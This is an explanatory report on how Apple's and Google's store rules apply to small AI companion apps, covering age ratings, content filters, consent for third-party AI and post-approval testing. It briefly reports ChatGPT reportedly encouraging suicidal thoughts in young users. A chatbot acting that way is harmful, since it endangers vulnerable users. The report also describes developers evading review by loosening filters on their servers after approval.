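# App store rules and safety standards in small AI companion apps

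## What is an AI companion app, and what power does an app store have over it?

An AI companion app is a program built mainly for an ongoing simulated relationship, or for role-play, with an AI character. The user designs the character or picks one from a catalogue, then talks with it by text or voice, sometimes for months, as a friend, a partner or a figure in a story. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi are among the best known. On phones, people get these apps mainly through Apple's App Store on iPhones and iPads, and Google Play on Android devices. This makes Apple and Google distribution gatekeepers, meaning they can decide whether an app reaches users. Many companion apps come from small firms, and the gatekeepers' rules could push those firms toward the safety practices of the big AI companies. Users may instead go to the firms with the weakest limits.

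### Companion apps and general chatbots

People also turn to ChatGPT for company, so companion apps need a careful definition. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) used three tests. An app had to offer characters with a lasting identity, allow free conversation, and have an AI model write the characters' lines. The second test rules out story games where the player picks from fixed replies. Of the apps that passed, the study kept those whose characters exist at least partly for emotional, social or romantic contact, and dropped those that offered only helpers such as a "tattoo designer". ChatGPT and Claude fail the identity test because they have names but no persistent social persona. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was a borderline case because at the time its iPhone version had a "companions" feature and its Android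 version did not.

Most people who seek company from AI use a general-purpose chatbot rather than a companion app. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) studied 467 American and British adults who talk with AI socially, of whom 74.9% named a general-purpose model as their companion and 19.7% named a dedicated app. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of that third, 68% had used general-purpose AI and 5% a purpose-built companion. Both samples include only adults, and minors may behave differently. Still, stricter store rules for companion apps would leave most of this activity in the products of the larger labs, meaning the developers of leading general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI,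 Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

### How many there are, and how small

The usual growth figures are 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) takes them from a 2025 article. The two earlier figures may count apps launched in those years rather than all the apps then running, in which case the series exaggerates the growth. Brigham and colleagues searched the App Store and Google Play in October 2025 for "AI Companion", "AI Girlfriend" and "AI Boyfriend" and ended up with 489 different apps, of which 188 were only on the App Store, 231 only on Google Play and 70 on both. In July 2026 the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io published a count of 4,346 listings, 2,882 on the App Store and 1,464 on Google Play, according to PPC Land's *Buyers lose age ratings on 60% of 4,346 AI companion apps*.

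The ninefold rise in the count over nine months partly reflects different methods. Brigham and colleagues could collect at most 249 results per search term from each store and then screened each app against their tests, while Deepsee.io started from the titles and descriptions of thousands of AI apps. Definitions affect the total just as much. AJC's *Does loving an AI companion sound crazy* (2026) reports that the app-data firm Appfigures put the number of new companion apps in 2025 alone at 3,200, more than double the year before. That figure must use a looser definition than the count of 337 active apps in July 2025. A strict definition gives hundreds of apps and a loose one gives thousands, but the number is rising under both.

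Most of these apps are small. In the Deepsee.io data, the ten biggest companion apps on Google Play account for about 44% of all downloads, and 86% of the listings have 100,000 downloads or fewer.

A "small companion app" here means one from a company outside the leading labs and large platforms, however many users it has. Some of these apps have very large audiences. Linky AI has more than 10 million downloads on Google Play, and the analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that its developers took $700,000 in a single month through in-app purchases across the two stores, according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) cites figures of over 30.7 million downloads and about 542,000 monthly active users for Replika, which is made by Luka. Download counts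 can therefore be much higher than the number of people actively using an app. Character.AI and Talkie each have 50 million downloads listed on Google Play.

A company's size affects its bargaining power with an app store. Google or Meta could survive losing one app from a store, but a company whose whole business is one companion app, and which gets most of its customers through one or two app stores, has far more to fear from a rejection.

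### From the model to the user

A companion app sits in the middle of a chain that starts with the model supplier, the company or open-weight release (a model whose files anyone can download and run) that provides the language model. Small developers often rent the model. In 2023, Appfigures' *AI Chatbots Are Flooding the App Store and Google Play* described many of the new apps as "thin-wrappers" around OpenAI's technology. It counted 398 apps with "chatbot" in their names released since January of that year, compared with 70 in all of 2022.

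The app developer writes the instructions that turn a general model into a jealous boyfriend or a patient friend, adds memory, pictures and voice, and decides what to filter. Many apps, including HiWaifu and Linky, also offer user-made characters, which are chatbot personas that one user creates and others can talk to. The developer runs the catalogue of these characters.

The store then lists the app and usually handles payment. When a customer buys a subscription through the store's own payment system, the store keeps a commission, historically 15% or 30% depending on the developer's size and the type of purchase. According to PPC Land's account of the Deepsee.io research, well under 5% of users pay for a companion subscription, so free versions carry ads to bring in money. The user sees a character and a price, and may not know which company's model is writing the replies.

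Apple holds the developer responsible for everything inside an app, including code from other companies. In an early case involving AI, in March 2023, Apple refused an update to BlueMail, an email app that had begun using ChatGPT to draft messages, unless its developer, Blix, either raised the age restriction to 17 or added content filtering, as reported in MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older* (2023). Apple was worried about what OpenAI's model might write for a child, but it required Blix to make the change. PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure* describes a November 2025 revision that extended Apple's privacy disclosure requirements to AI applications.

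### What the stores can do

An app store's most direct power is app review, its check of an app or update before listing it. Apple reviews every app, update and in-app purchase, and finishes 90% of submissions in under 24 hours, according to Apple's *App Review*. Over 40% of unresolved issues concern crashes, placeholder text, missing information and similar faults. The developer has to supply a working login and keep the servers running so that a reviewer can talk to the character. But the reviewer sees the app only briefly, and it behaves differently in every conversation. Because the model usually runs on a server, the developer can also change the model or its instructions the next day without submitting anything to Apple. *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Apple revised its guidelines in October 2026 to deal with "bait-and-switch"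 apps, which change after approval.

The age rating is the minimum-age label on an app's listing, and parental controls rely on it. On the App Store, the developer fills in a questionnaire about the app's content and features, and Apple converts the answers into a rating, according to Apple's *App Store Connect Help*. Google spokesman Dan Jackson told the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on Google Play, according to the group's *Dangerous by Design*. A store can still change which questions developers must answer. Since November 16, 2026, Apple has required them to declare any virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. Such an app gets an 18+ rating, and every developer has until January 12, 2027 to respond, Levytam (2026) reported in *Apple to Require 18+ Ratings for Dating Apps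 and Romantic Virtual Companions*.

Search placement gets less attention than review, but it may matter more for an unknown firm. Thousands of companion listings compete for the same few search terms, so the order of results strongly affects which apps get downloaded. Stores do not always use this power carefully. Both stores ban nudify apps, which turn photographs of real people into sexual images without their consent, but an investigation announced in Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) found that both stores' search results, ads and autocomplete suggestions sometimes led users to such apps.

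The commission gives a store some leverage over price and a stake in each app's sales. That stake weakens the incentive to enforce rules strictly, at least a little, because a store that removes a popular companion app loses its share of the subscription revenue.

In June 2026 Apple spelled out how its sanctions escalate for apps that carry content from users, and MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reprints the wording. Apple first asks the developer to remove the offending content and provide a plan for doing better. If the response does not satisfy Apple, it may take the app down until the developer can show improvement. For egregious or repeated violations, Apple can remove the app immediately and expel the developer from the Apple Developer Program, the membership a company needs to publish on the App Store. Expulsion is by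 far the harshest sanction because it covers every app the company has. A developer who thinks a reviewer made a mistake can appeal to Apple's App Review Board.

Outsiders often cannot tell why an app has disappeared from a store, which makes it hard to judge how much the stores do. Brigham and colleagues collected 881 listings in October 2025, and 31 were gone by the time they finished classifying them. They could not tell whether the developer or the store had removed them.

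### Where that power stops

Websites are the largest gap in an app store's power over companion apps. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* refer developers who dislike the rules to "the open Internet", which iPhone users can reach through the Safari browser. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) scanned 110 platforms, mostly browser-based, and classed 49 of them as romantic or sexual. Those sites drew around 29 million unique visitors a month worldwide. Many firms also offer the same companion both in an app and on a website. Juneja and Lomidze held all their test conversations with Replika through an automated web browser, which is outside any app store's review.

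A store also has little control over copies already on people's phones. When it removes an app, new users cannot download it and existing users stop getting updates, but an installed copy usually keeps working as long as the developer runs the servers. On Android, users can also install apps from other stores or from a file on the developer's site, and Google Play's content rules do not apply to apps installed in these ways.

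For years Apple allowed nothing similar on the iPhone. Developers can now offer iPhone apps through alternative marketplaces or their own websites in the European Union, and through alternative marketplaces in Japan. ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026) records that by June 2026 Apple had replaced its mention of those two places with the broader "some markets and certain platforms". Apple still checks these apps through notarization, which is narrower than App Store review. In the April 2026 text of the guidelines, Apple applied its rules on physical harm, data security, hidden features and honest age-rating answers to notarized apps, but not its ban on overtly sexual material or its general requirement to filter and act on what users post. A companion app that is too explicit for the App Store could therefore, in principle, still reach iPhones in the European Union. Apple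 can, however, block a misleadingly marketed app from installing through these channels and close the developer's account.

### Two hypotheses

The first possibility is convergence, in which small firms adopt the safety practices of the larger labs because app stores require them to and can cut off their access to customers. If so, new measures should appear soon after a store changes a rule or threatens a removal, even at firms that had shown no interest before. These measures might be filters, crisis messages for suicidal users, or better age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age, from self-declaration to an identity check. Apps that refuse should lose their listings and shrink. A small companion app and a leading chatbot should also give more similar results each year when run through the same test conversation. These predictions assume that the stores require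 what the labs do. If the rules omit a practice, a firm could obey all of them and still be far behind the labs on it.

The rival hypothesis is that firms compete by loosening limits, winning users by permitting what stricter rivals refuse. If so, permissive apps should gain downloads and revenue, and an app that tightens its limits should lose customers to one that hasn't. Much of the compliance should also be superficial. Developers would tidy the screenshots and answer the questionnaire, but leave the conversations unchanged and send anyone who wants more to a website.

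A company might offer an iPhone app without explicit content and also run an explicit website. This would satisfy Apple but do little to protect users, who could still open the website in a browser.

Comparing versions of the same firm's app is more informative about a store's influence than timing alone, because laws, lawsuits and model suppliers may push a firm in the same direction as the store in the same month. The comparison can be between the store version and the website, or between the App Store and Google Play versions. A lawsuit or a supplier's ban would tend to affect both versions, so a difference between them suggests the store's influence. Deepsee.io found that of 306 companion apps on both stores, 106, including Character.AI and Replika, had a rating open to minors on Google Play but were rated 17+ on the App Store. Only four had the reverse pattern. Apple's store does seem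 to get stricter labels from the same developers, though a developer can change a label without changing the chat.

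## What do Apple and Google require of companion apps?

Apple and Google require AI companion apps to follow their general rules on sexual material, users' posts, chatbots, personal data and age ratings. Neither store has a separate rulebook for companions, and most of the general rules were written with other products in mind. The clearest exception is an age-rating question about virtual companions that Apple introduced in November 2026. Apple's general rules are its numbered App Review Guidelines, which it revised in February, June and October 2026. Google publishes separate policies on each subject and changes some of them every few months.

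### Sexual and harmful content

Apple's guideline 1.1 bans content that is offensive, upsetting or "just plain creepy", and guideline 1.1.4 bans overtly sexual or pornographic material. Apple defines this as explicit descriptions or displays of sexual organs or activities meant to stimulate erotic "rather than aesthetic or emotional feelings". Because descriptions count, a text-only chat can break the rule. In June 2021 Apple barred "hookup" apps that may include pornography, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines* (2021). The next year it extended the wording to cover human trafficking and exploitation (Apple, *App Store Review Guideline updates now available*, 2022).

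Apple allows romance and some sexual content in apps with a suitable age rating. Its *Age ratings values and definitions* includes implied sexual activity and "erotic or sensual dialog" in the category "Sexual Content or Nudity". If a developer declares any graphic sexual content, even infrequent, Apple labels the app "Unrated" and does not publish it on the App Store. A romantic chatbot can produce graphic sexual content in a single reply, so the developer needs some way to check what the model writes.

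Google regulates companion apps mainly through its policy on AI-generated content, which it announced in October 2023, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Android generative AI rules* (2023). The policy covers any chatbot app where conversation is a central feature, which includes every companion app. Google's *AI-Generated Content* requires developers to prevent their models from generating restricted content, such as material that facilitates child abuse. Users must also be able to report an offensive reply without leaving the app. Google says developers "should" use those reports to improve their filters, a weaker term than the "must" it uses for the reporting feature.

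Google's guidance on the policy lists AI apps "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying" among its examples of violations. Google's test depends on the app's purpose, while Apple's depends on how explicit the content is. A companion app sold mainly for erotic chat could therefore fail on Google Play even if its model never produced graphic content, but might still pass on the App Store with an 18+ rating.

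Google's list also includes content that encourages self-harm. Apple's closest rule is guideline 1.4, which lets Apple reject apps that risk physical harm. Its examples cover medical measurements, drug doses, drink-driving and dangerous challenges. A reviewer could extend the rule to a chatbot that encourages distressed users to hurt themselves, but Apple doesn't mention that case.

### Content that users make

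A user-made character almost certainly counts as user-generated content under both stores' rules. Apple's guideline 1.2 requires apps with such content to have a filter for objectionable material, a way to report offensive content and get a timely response, a way to block abusive users, and published contact details.

Until October 2026, it was unclear whether guideline 1.2 applied to an app in which only the AI writes for the user. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple then reworded the guideline's opening to cover apps that let users "create, generate, upload, share" content, and gave "AI content creation apps" as an example. A chatbot that writes love letters and draws portraits on request closely resembles such an app. A companion app with no public catalogue may therefore now need the four safeguards too, though the wording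 does not make this certain.

Google's *User Generated Content* defines the term as content that users contribute and that at least some other users can see. This covers a character that its author publishes to a catalogue, but not a private chat with an AI partner. The developer must make users accept terms before they create or upload anything, define and prohibit objectionable content in those terms, and moderate continuously.

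Apple's published guidelines leave much to the individual reviewer. In *Guideline 1.2*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer lists a reviewer's demands for an app with a feed of users' posts. They included an 18+ rating, terms that declare no tolerance for objectionable content, and a way to remove a post from the feed at once. The developer also had to act on reports within 24 hours by deleting the content and ejecting whoever posted it. The guideline itself mentions only "timely responses", with no number of hours. This is the account of one developer, who also complained that the app had been in review for just five minutes, but it suggests that small firms can face demands they could not have read in advance.

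Since June 8, 2026, Apple has also required developers whose apps contain violating content to submit a plan for improvement, the first step in an escalation that can end in expulsion. Because Apple asks for the plan only after it finds a violation, a new companion app can reach the store without a written moderation plan. The June revision also added an instruction about children, which ConductAtlas records: "Make sure kids are getting age-appropriate experiences inside your app." Apple put this instruction in the introduction to the guidelines and gave no test for whether an app meets it.

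Guideline 1.2.1, which Apple added in June 2021, covers apps where a community of "creators" makes experiences for other users. A catalogue of user-made characters fits this description well. In November 2025 Apple added an age-gating requirement for these apps (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*). They must let users identify content that exceeds the app's age rating, and they must restrict underage users' access based on "verified or declared age". A birth date that a user types in is a declared age, so a firm can comply without checking anyone's identity.

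An older exception may matter more to a company that runs the same companion as an app and a website. Apple lets apps that show user-generated content from a web-based service display "incidental" mature content, as long as it is hidden by default and the user turns it on through the website. Apple still bans overtly sexual material, but a companion company could put the setting for racier characters on its website, which an Apple reviewer would have to check separately.

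Apple may remove an app without notice if people use it mainly for certain purposes, including pornography, threats and bullying. On February 6, 2026, it added "random or anonymous chat" to the list, according to MacTech's *Apple updates its app review guidelines with expanded list of apps* (2026). The phrase appears next to "Chatroulette-style experiences", which pair strangers by video, so it most likely refers to chat between people rather than with an AI. A companion app that opened anonymous group rooms around its characters would be at greater risk of removal.

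### Chatbots that run outside the app

Apple's guideline 4.7 covers software that an app offers users but that isn't included in the download. It has listed chatbots, along with mini games, streaming games and plug-ins, since at least the November 2025 edition. Most companion characters run on a server, so the rule seems to apply to them. It makes the developer responsible for everything the chatbots do in the app and repeats the requirements for filtering, reporting and blocking. The developer must also get the user's explicit consent each time before sharing data with an individual chatbot.

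Guideline 4.7.4 requires an index of all such software, with a link to each item. This makes sense for 20 mini games but is awkward for a role-play app where users publish thousands of characters, all produced by one language model. Apple does not define "chatbot", so the developer may need a link for every character, or a single entry for the model might be enough.

Like the creator rule, Guideline 4.7.5 requires an app to mark software that exceeds its age rating and to use verified or declared age to keep underage users away from it. This duty covers only content rated above the app itself, so an app rated 13+ that offers some characters for adults must separate those characters. An app with the top rating of 18+ cannot contain anything rated higher, because the next step up is "Unrated", which Apple does not allow on the store. On a plain reading, then, 4.7.5 does not require an adults-only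 companion app to ask users their age.

### Consent before a chat goes to a model supplier

Small firms often rent their language model, so users' messages go to a second company. Since November 2025, Apple's guideline 5.1.2(i) has required developers to disclose clearly where they will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. A sentence deep in a privacy policy would not count as explicit permission. It makes sense for a companion app to ask on a screen before the first message, since people tell these characters about their sex lives, their health and their marriages.

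Apple may remove an app that shares data without consent and expel its developer. The rule also applies to notarized iPhone apps distributed outside the App Store. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines shares no data with a model supplier, so it does not need to ask users for consent to do so.

In July 2026 Google told developers that its User Data requirements "also apply to third-party AI integrations", including those on use, disclosure and consent. It called this a clarification and said its enforcement practices would not change. Apple's and Google's rules here regulate privacy, so a developer can get proper consent and still send the chat to a model with hardly any safety training.

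### Apple's age ratings and the 18+ rule

Developers fill out Apple's rating questionnaire, which covers many types of content, by declaring whether the app has none, some or a lot of each. Their answers determine whether the app is rated 4+, 9+, 13+, 16+ or 18+. Devices with operating systems older than version 26 still use an earlier scale that stops at 17+.

A romantic app's rating has depended heavily on whether its sexual or suggestive content counts as "infrequent" or "frequent." Sexual content gives a 13+ rating if infrequent and 18+ if frequent, while suggestive themes give 9+ if infrequent and 16+ if frequent. These categories suit a film or a game, where the developer knows every scene. A companion app has no fixed script, so one user may never see an erotic line while another sees little else. When Apple overhauled the ratings in July 2025, it told developers to account for "AI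 assistants and chatbot functionality" in judging how often sensitive content appears, the Apple news site 9to5Mac reported. Developers still had to work out the frequency themselves, and one who judged erotic dialogue to be infrequent could give a romantic companion a 13+ rating.

Apple told developers about the new rule on November 2, 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). Apple's notice, *New age rating content descriptors in App Store Connect*, creates a category called "Dating and Relationships". It covers features for dating or forming relationships with other people, and any virtual companion that "engages a user in sexual or romantic content". An app that includes either gets a minimum rating of 18+, regardless of how often the content appears.

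On its help page, Apple describes such a companion as a "persistent" character, avatar or chat partner whose exchanges with the user are romantic or sexual, "whether scripted or generated".

- Romance is enough. A chaste AI boyfriend who sends good-night messages counts as much as an erotic one.
- Pre-written characters count too, so a dating-simulation game with no AI in it may also need an 18+ rating.
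- A companion that stays a friend, a coach or a study partner is outside the category.
- There is no minimum share. Tech Times UK notes that the rating applies even if romance is only one part of what an app does.

The last of these is a problem for role-play platforms because the rating applies to the whole app. One catalogue section of romantic characters would seem to make the entire app 18+. Apple lets social media developers avoid a similar problem by declaring that they have disabled the social features for users under 13, but it lists no such option for companions. A platform that wants to keep its teenage users has to stop all its characters from becoming romantic, including the ones users write. It is unclear whether the rule covers a general-purpose chatbot when a user asks it to play a girlfriend. The word "persistent" suggests that it does not, at least if the character disappears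 when the chat ends.

Apple is phasing in the requirement. The question appeared in App Store Connect, the website where developers manage their listings, on November 16, 2026. Since then, developers have had to answer it when they submit an update or change the questionnaire. All apps, including those with no characters or dating, must have an answer by January 12, 2027. According to *Apple will start mandating age requirements for dating apps* (Moon, 2026), the declarations let Apple apply the proper rating. As of early December, some romantic companion apps may therefore still carry their old, lower ratings without having missed a deadline. When Tech Times UK reported on the change, Apple had not confirmed what ratings Character.AI and Replika would receive.

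The notice lists no penalty for missing the January date. When an earlier set of questions was due on January 31, 2026, Apple warned developers that they would be unable to submit updates until they answered, according to *Apple's age rating deadline*, a post on its developer forum. That is a problem for a game that needs new levels, but a companion firm can change its characters, prompts and model from its own server, so it could go without app updates for a long time.

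The rule applies worldwide, though the rating is labeled A18 in Brazil, 19+ in South Korea and 18+ in Vietnam. In Brazil, a developer who thinks its app deserves a lower rating can ask the Ministry of Justice for an official rating.

A child cannot get a companion app rated 18+ if their parents have limited the phone to apps for younger users. Without such limits, the rating is mostly a warning, except where the law requires age checks.

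### Google's rules on minors

Google has a stronger tool but has not applied it to companion apps. Google's *Policy announcement* (2025) introduced the Age-Restricted Content and Functionality policy on October 30, 2025. It requires apps with matchmaking, dating or real-money gambling to block minors using features in Play Console, Google's website for developers. The main feature, Restrict Minor Access, keeps minors away from the app, whereas Apple's rating relies on parents to do so. Existing apps had until January 28, 2026 to comply, according to Google's list of deadlines.

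Google has since changed the policy twice. In April 2026 it excused apps in which dating is an incidental feature, provided that they maintain "effective alternative age-gating mechanisms." In July it announced that the policy would extend to anonymous chat and random chat apps from August 26, 2026, as Google's *Preview* (2026) sets out. On that date, Google also began prohibiting developers of anonymous chat apps from targeting children.

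None of these announcements mentions AI companions. Dating, matchmaking, and anonymous or random chat, in the ordinary sense, all connect two people. A developer could fairly conclude that an AI girlfriend app fits none of these categories and does not have to use Restrict Minor Access. The policy would apply if the app began introducing users to each other.

Companion apps on Google Play therefore depend on ordinary age ratings and on the developer's separate declaration of which age groups the app is for. Google does not allow unrated apps. If the declared audience includes both children and adults, Google requires a neutral age screen, which does not hint at which answer gets the user in. Google says the screen is meant to ensure that children see only non-personalised ads, so it does nothing about how a character talks to a 12-year-old. Deepsee.io found laxer ratings on Google Play for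 the same apps, but it did its count months before Apple's new category existed, so the difference between the two stores' rules on romance cannot explain that finding.

### Intimate images and features that appear after approval

Many companion apps now produce pictures as well as text. If users can upload a photo to give a character a face, the app may be able to make sexual images of a real person. Apple and Google both tightened the wording of their store rules on this in the second half of 2026.

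Google made the first statement, on August 25. In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Ron Aquino (2026), who runs trust and safety for Google Play, presents the ban on non-consensual sexual content as existing policy and focuses on how developers should prove they comply. Reviewers need a test account with access to every AI feature, including those behind a paywall or limited to certain countries. Developers should keep records of the prompts they tried, for example to show that the model refuses to undress a person in a photograph. Google will also keep testing apps after the first review, since their AI features may change.

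It is not entirely clear how much of this is compulsory. Aquino refers to "enhanced requirements" for generative AI apps, but presents the test accounts and records as ways to avoid delays in review. He offers the technical advice as best practice, including a warning against relying only on the underlying model's own safety filters. That advice is aimed at small firms that rent their models. Under the written policy, the app should not produce such images, but the developer still decides how to prevent them.

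Aquino is firmer about advertising. Google will act against an app that advertises sexually explicit or "nudifying" capabilities on any platform, even if the app doesn't have them. A fairly tame companion app could break this rule with one racy ad on a social network. The developer is responsible even if an outside agency made the ad.

Apple's changes followed on October 16, with a news post telling developers that apps must "proactively prevent and remove" nonconsensual intimate imagery, including images from AI tools. Rijo found a gap between the post and the published guideline. The guideline lists such imagery among its opening "challenges", alongside copyright problems and anonymous bullying, and the four safeguards that follow are substantively unchanged. Developers without appropriate safeguards "may be considered" in violation of Apple's code of conduct, which lets Apple punish them,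 but the rule adds less of a new technical duty than the post suggested.

On the same day, Apple made its ban on hidden features and bait-and-switch apps a separate guideline, 2.5.19. Apple had long required developers to describe every new feature specifically in their notes for the reviewer. The ban is harder to apply when a companion app changes its behavior without adding a new feature. For example, a firm might get approval with a strict filter and loosen it on its server a week later. The buttons and screens are the same, but the character will now describe sex in detail. Apple's post refers to "adding features or functionality" that were not in the reviewed version. Loosening a filter arguably adds functionality, and if the new replies are explicit, they break guideline 1.1.4 in any case.

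### One app through both stores

Velvet Harbour is a hypothetical app from a two-person firm. Users talk with ready-made romantic partners or write their own characters, which they can publish in a catalogue with likes and a trending list. Subscribers can ask for pictures of a character and upload a photograph as a reference. Users cannot message one another. The firm rents its language model from a large supplier.

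The firm starts with Apple, where its first obstacle is a rule about originality rather than safety. MacRumors reported that since June 2026 Apple has told developers not to submit apps that are "indistinguishable from what's already widely available". Apple lists dating apps among the crowded categories and does not mention companions, but a reviewer who has already seen many AI girlfriend apps might well object to another. The firm would do well to explain how its app differs.

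Velvet Harbour next completes Apple's age questionnaire. It declares user-generated content, which on its own would allow a 4+ rating. Its trending list counts as a social media capability, which Apple has required developers to answer a question about since September 2026, and this raises the rating to at least 13+. Frequent suggestive themes raise it to 16+, and the romantic partners raise it to 18+. If the firm denied having romantic companions but answered every other question honestly, the app would be rated 16+, so whether it is open to 16-year-olds depends on the answer to the new question about romantic companions.

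Apple requires an app's icons, screenshots and previews to suit a 4+ audience, whatever the app's rating, so the firm must remove the lingerie pictures from its listing. It must also give the reviewer a working login, keep its servers on, and describe the picture feature in its review notes.

Inside the app, Velvet Harbour has to build the following for Apple:

- a request for permission before it sends the first message to the model supplier;
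- a privacy policy that users can find easily, and a way to delete an account within the app;
- a filter on what users publish, and on what the characters write and draw;
- buttons to report a character and to block its author, with somebody to deal with the reports;
- published contact details, and an index with links to the characters.

The firm has to block explicit sexual descriptions, sexual pictures of real people, and anything that exploits children. It might decide that the photo upload isn't worth the trouble. On a plain reading of Apple's guideline 4.7.5, it does not have to ask anyone's age.

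The consent request, filter and reporting button will also work for Google Play, provided that users can flag an individual reply from within the chat. Velvet Harbour must also show users its terms and have them accept before they write a character. Its test account must include the subscribers' picture feature, and the firm should have a file of failed attempts to undress people in photographs ready to send. It must also prevent characters from encouraging self-harm, which Google specifically lists.

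The firm behind Velvet Harbour fills in Google's ratings questionnaire and states which age groups the app is for. Unlike Apple, Google does not require it to declare that the app offers a romantic companion. The app does not seem to need Restrict Minor Access either, since it does not introduce users to each other. The greater risk is that Google will decide the app is primarily for sexual gratification. The firm can argue against this if it presents Velvet Harbour as interactive romance, but it would more or less concede the point by advertising uncensored chat.

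A year later, the firm adds a feature that introduces users who like the same characters. The app's App Store rating stays at 18+. On Google Play, the app now has matchmaking, so it must either use Restrict Minor Access or, if the feature is incidental, add its own effective age-gating to that feature. Google would thus require Velvet Harbour to keep minors out because it introduces users to each other, though Google had not required this for the AI partners during the previous year.

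### What a reviewer can check

For nearly every duty on Velvet Harbour's list, a reviewer can check one part and has to take the firm's word for the rest.

| Duty | A reviewer can check | The store relies on the developer for |
|---|---|---|
| Age rating | Whether a few test chats become romantic | How often sexual content appears across all users |
| Consent for third-party AI | Whether the request comes before the first message | Which companies really receive the chats |
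| Reporting and blocking | Whether the buttons work | Whether anybody reads the reports in time |
| Filtering | Whether the app refuses some obvious prompts | Whether the filter holds over weeks of chat |
| User-made characters | The catalogue on the day of review | Every character that users publish later |
| Age limits inside the app | Whether the app asks for an age | What it does about users who lie |
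| Safety tests for Google | The records, if the reviewer asks for them | Whether the firm left out the tests that went badly |
| No hidden features | Everything the test account shows | What the server shows to everyone else |

The items in the middle column are mostly screens and buttons, which a small firm can add in a few days. The items in the right column need continuing work and have more to do with what happens to users. A firm that wanted only to pass review would spend its money on the items in the middle column.

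App review is weakest where a server controls what an app does. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation of apps that posed as language tutors and workout coaches. Once downloaded, the app contacted a server, which used details such as the user's location to select either the innocent version or one that made explicit images. One apparent trigger was arriving through an ad on Meta's platforms, which an Apple or Google reviewer would not normally do. Tsai, a software developer, concludes that App Review cannot defend against this, and he is unimpressed that Apple responded by strengthening a guideline the apps were already breaking. A companion firm could use the same method more easily, because it would only have to change the model's instructions, not build a second interface.

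Repeated testing after approval is the most promising remedy in either store's rules, because it covers changes a firm makes on its server. Aquino describes it only for controls on intimate images and does not mention testing whether a character stays within its age rating or how it answers a user who talks about suicide.

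## Do the store rules ask for what the larger labs do?

The store rules require only part of what the larger labs do to protect users, and they come closest to matching the labs' practices on sexual content. Neither Apple nor Google requires a companion app to help a suicidal user or to avoid making people dependent on a character, while OpenAI has measures for both. The labs also differ widely from one another, so a small firm that wanted to match them would have to choose which lab to follow.

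OpenAI's ChatGPT is a useful comparison because so many young people use it. In a 2026 survey, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned it, far more than any other consumer chatbot, according to the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) from the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI brought most of its protections for minors together as ChatGPT for Teens, which is a set of settings, instructions and filters, not a separate app or model. ChatGPT turns them on for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to people aged 13 to 17.

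### What OpenAI does

OpenAI starts by estimating a user's age. During the rollout in January 2026, it said its software bases the estimate on how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation. According to Android Authority, the software can move an account into the teen version whatever birth date the user entered, and it treats the user as under 18 if it can't tell their age. Most adults never have to prove their age, but those wrongly placed in the teen version can send a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company, to get the full version back.

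For teenagers, ChatGPT filters material on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sex, and they cannot turn the filter off. OpenAI also restricts how the chatbot presents itself. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, rules out first-person sexual or violent role-play with under-18s, even when it isn't graphic. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also bars the chatbot from using romantic wording, leading teenagers to rely on it emotionally, or hinting at feelings of its own. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that the chatbot should not call itself a friend either. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that the company had looked for cues that might make a teenager "kind of develop a relationship to it".

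Companion apps are built around those same cues, so a firm that applied OpenAI's rules to its teenage users could no longer offer them a companion and would have to turn them away. Age assurance therefore matters more for a companion app than for ChatGPT, which can still help teenagers with schoolwork without acting like a friend.

Parents can link their account to a teenager's if the teenager agrees. They can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, or switch off voice conversations, image generation and saved memories. They cannot read the chats (TechRepublic, *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*), but OpenAI alerts them in a few high-risk situations. When software detects signs of serious self-harm, trained reviewers examine the case, and OpenAI shares only what parents or emergency responders need to keep the teenager safe, according to OpenAI (2025). In July 2026 the company began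 alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity (OpenAI, *Einführung von Kindersicherungen*). The August launch added alerts about eating disorders.

Some crisis measures also apply during the conversation. ChatGPT may show a panel with crisis resources, and a "safety router" sends emotional requests to more restrictive models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI introduced the router after incidents in which ChatGPT reportedly encouraged suicidal thoughts in young users.

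Dependence is harder to measure because a user who talks to a chatbot every day may be healthy. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment, where someone neglects other relationships, duties or their own well-being for the chatbot. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment, which was more than a million people at the time. It also said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model.

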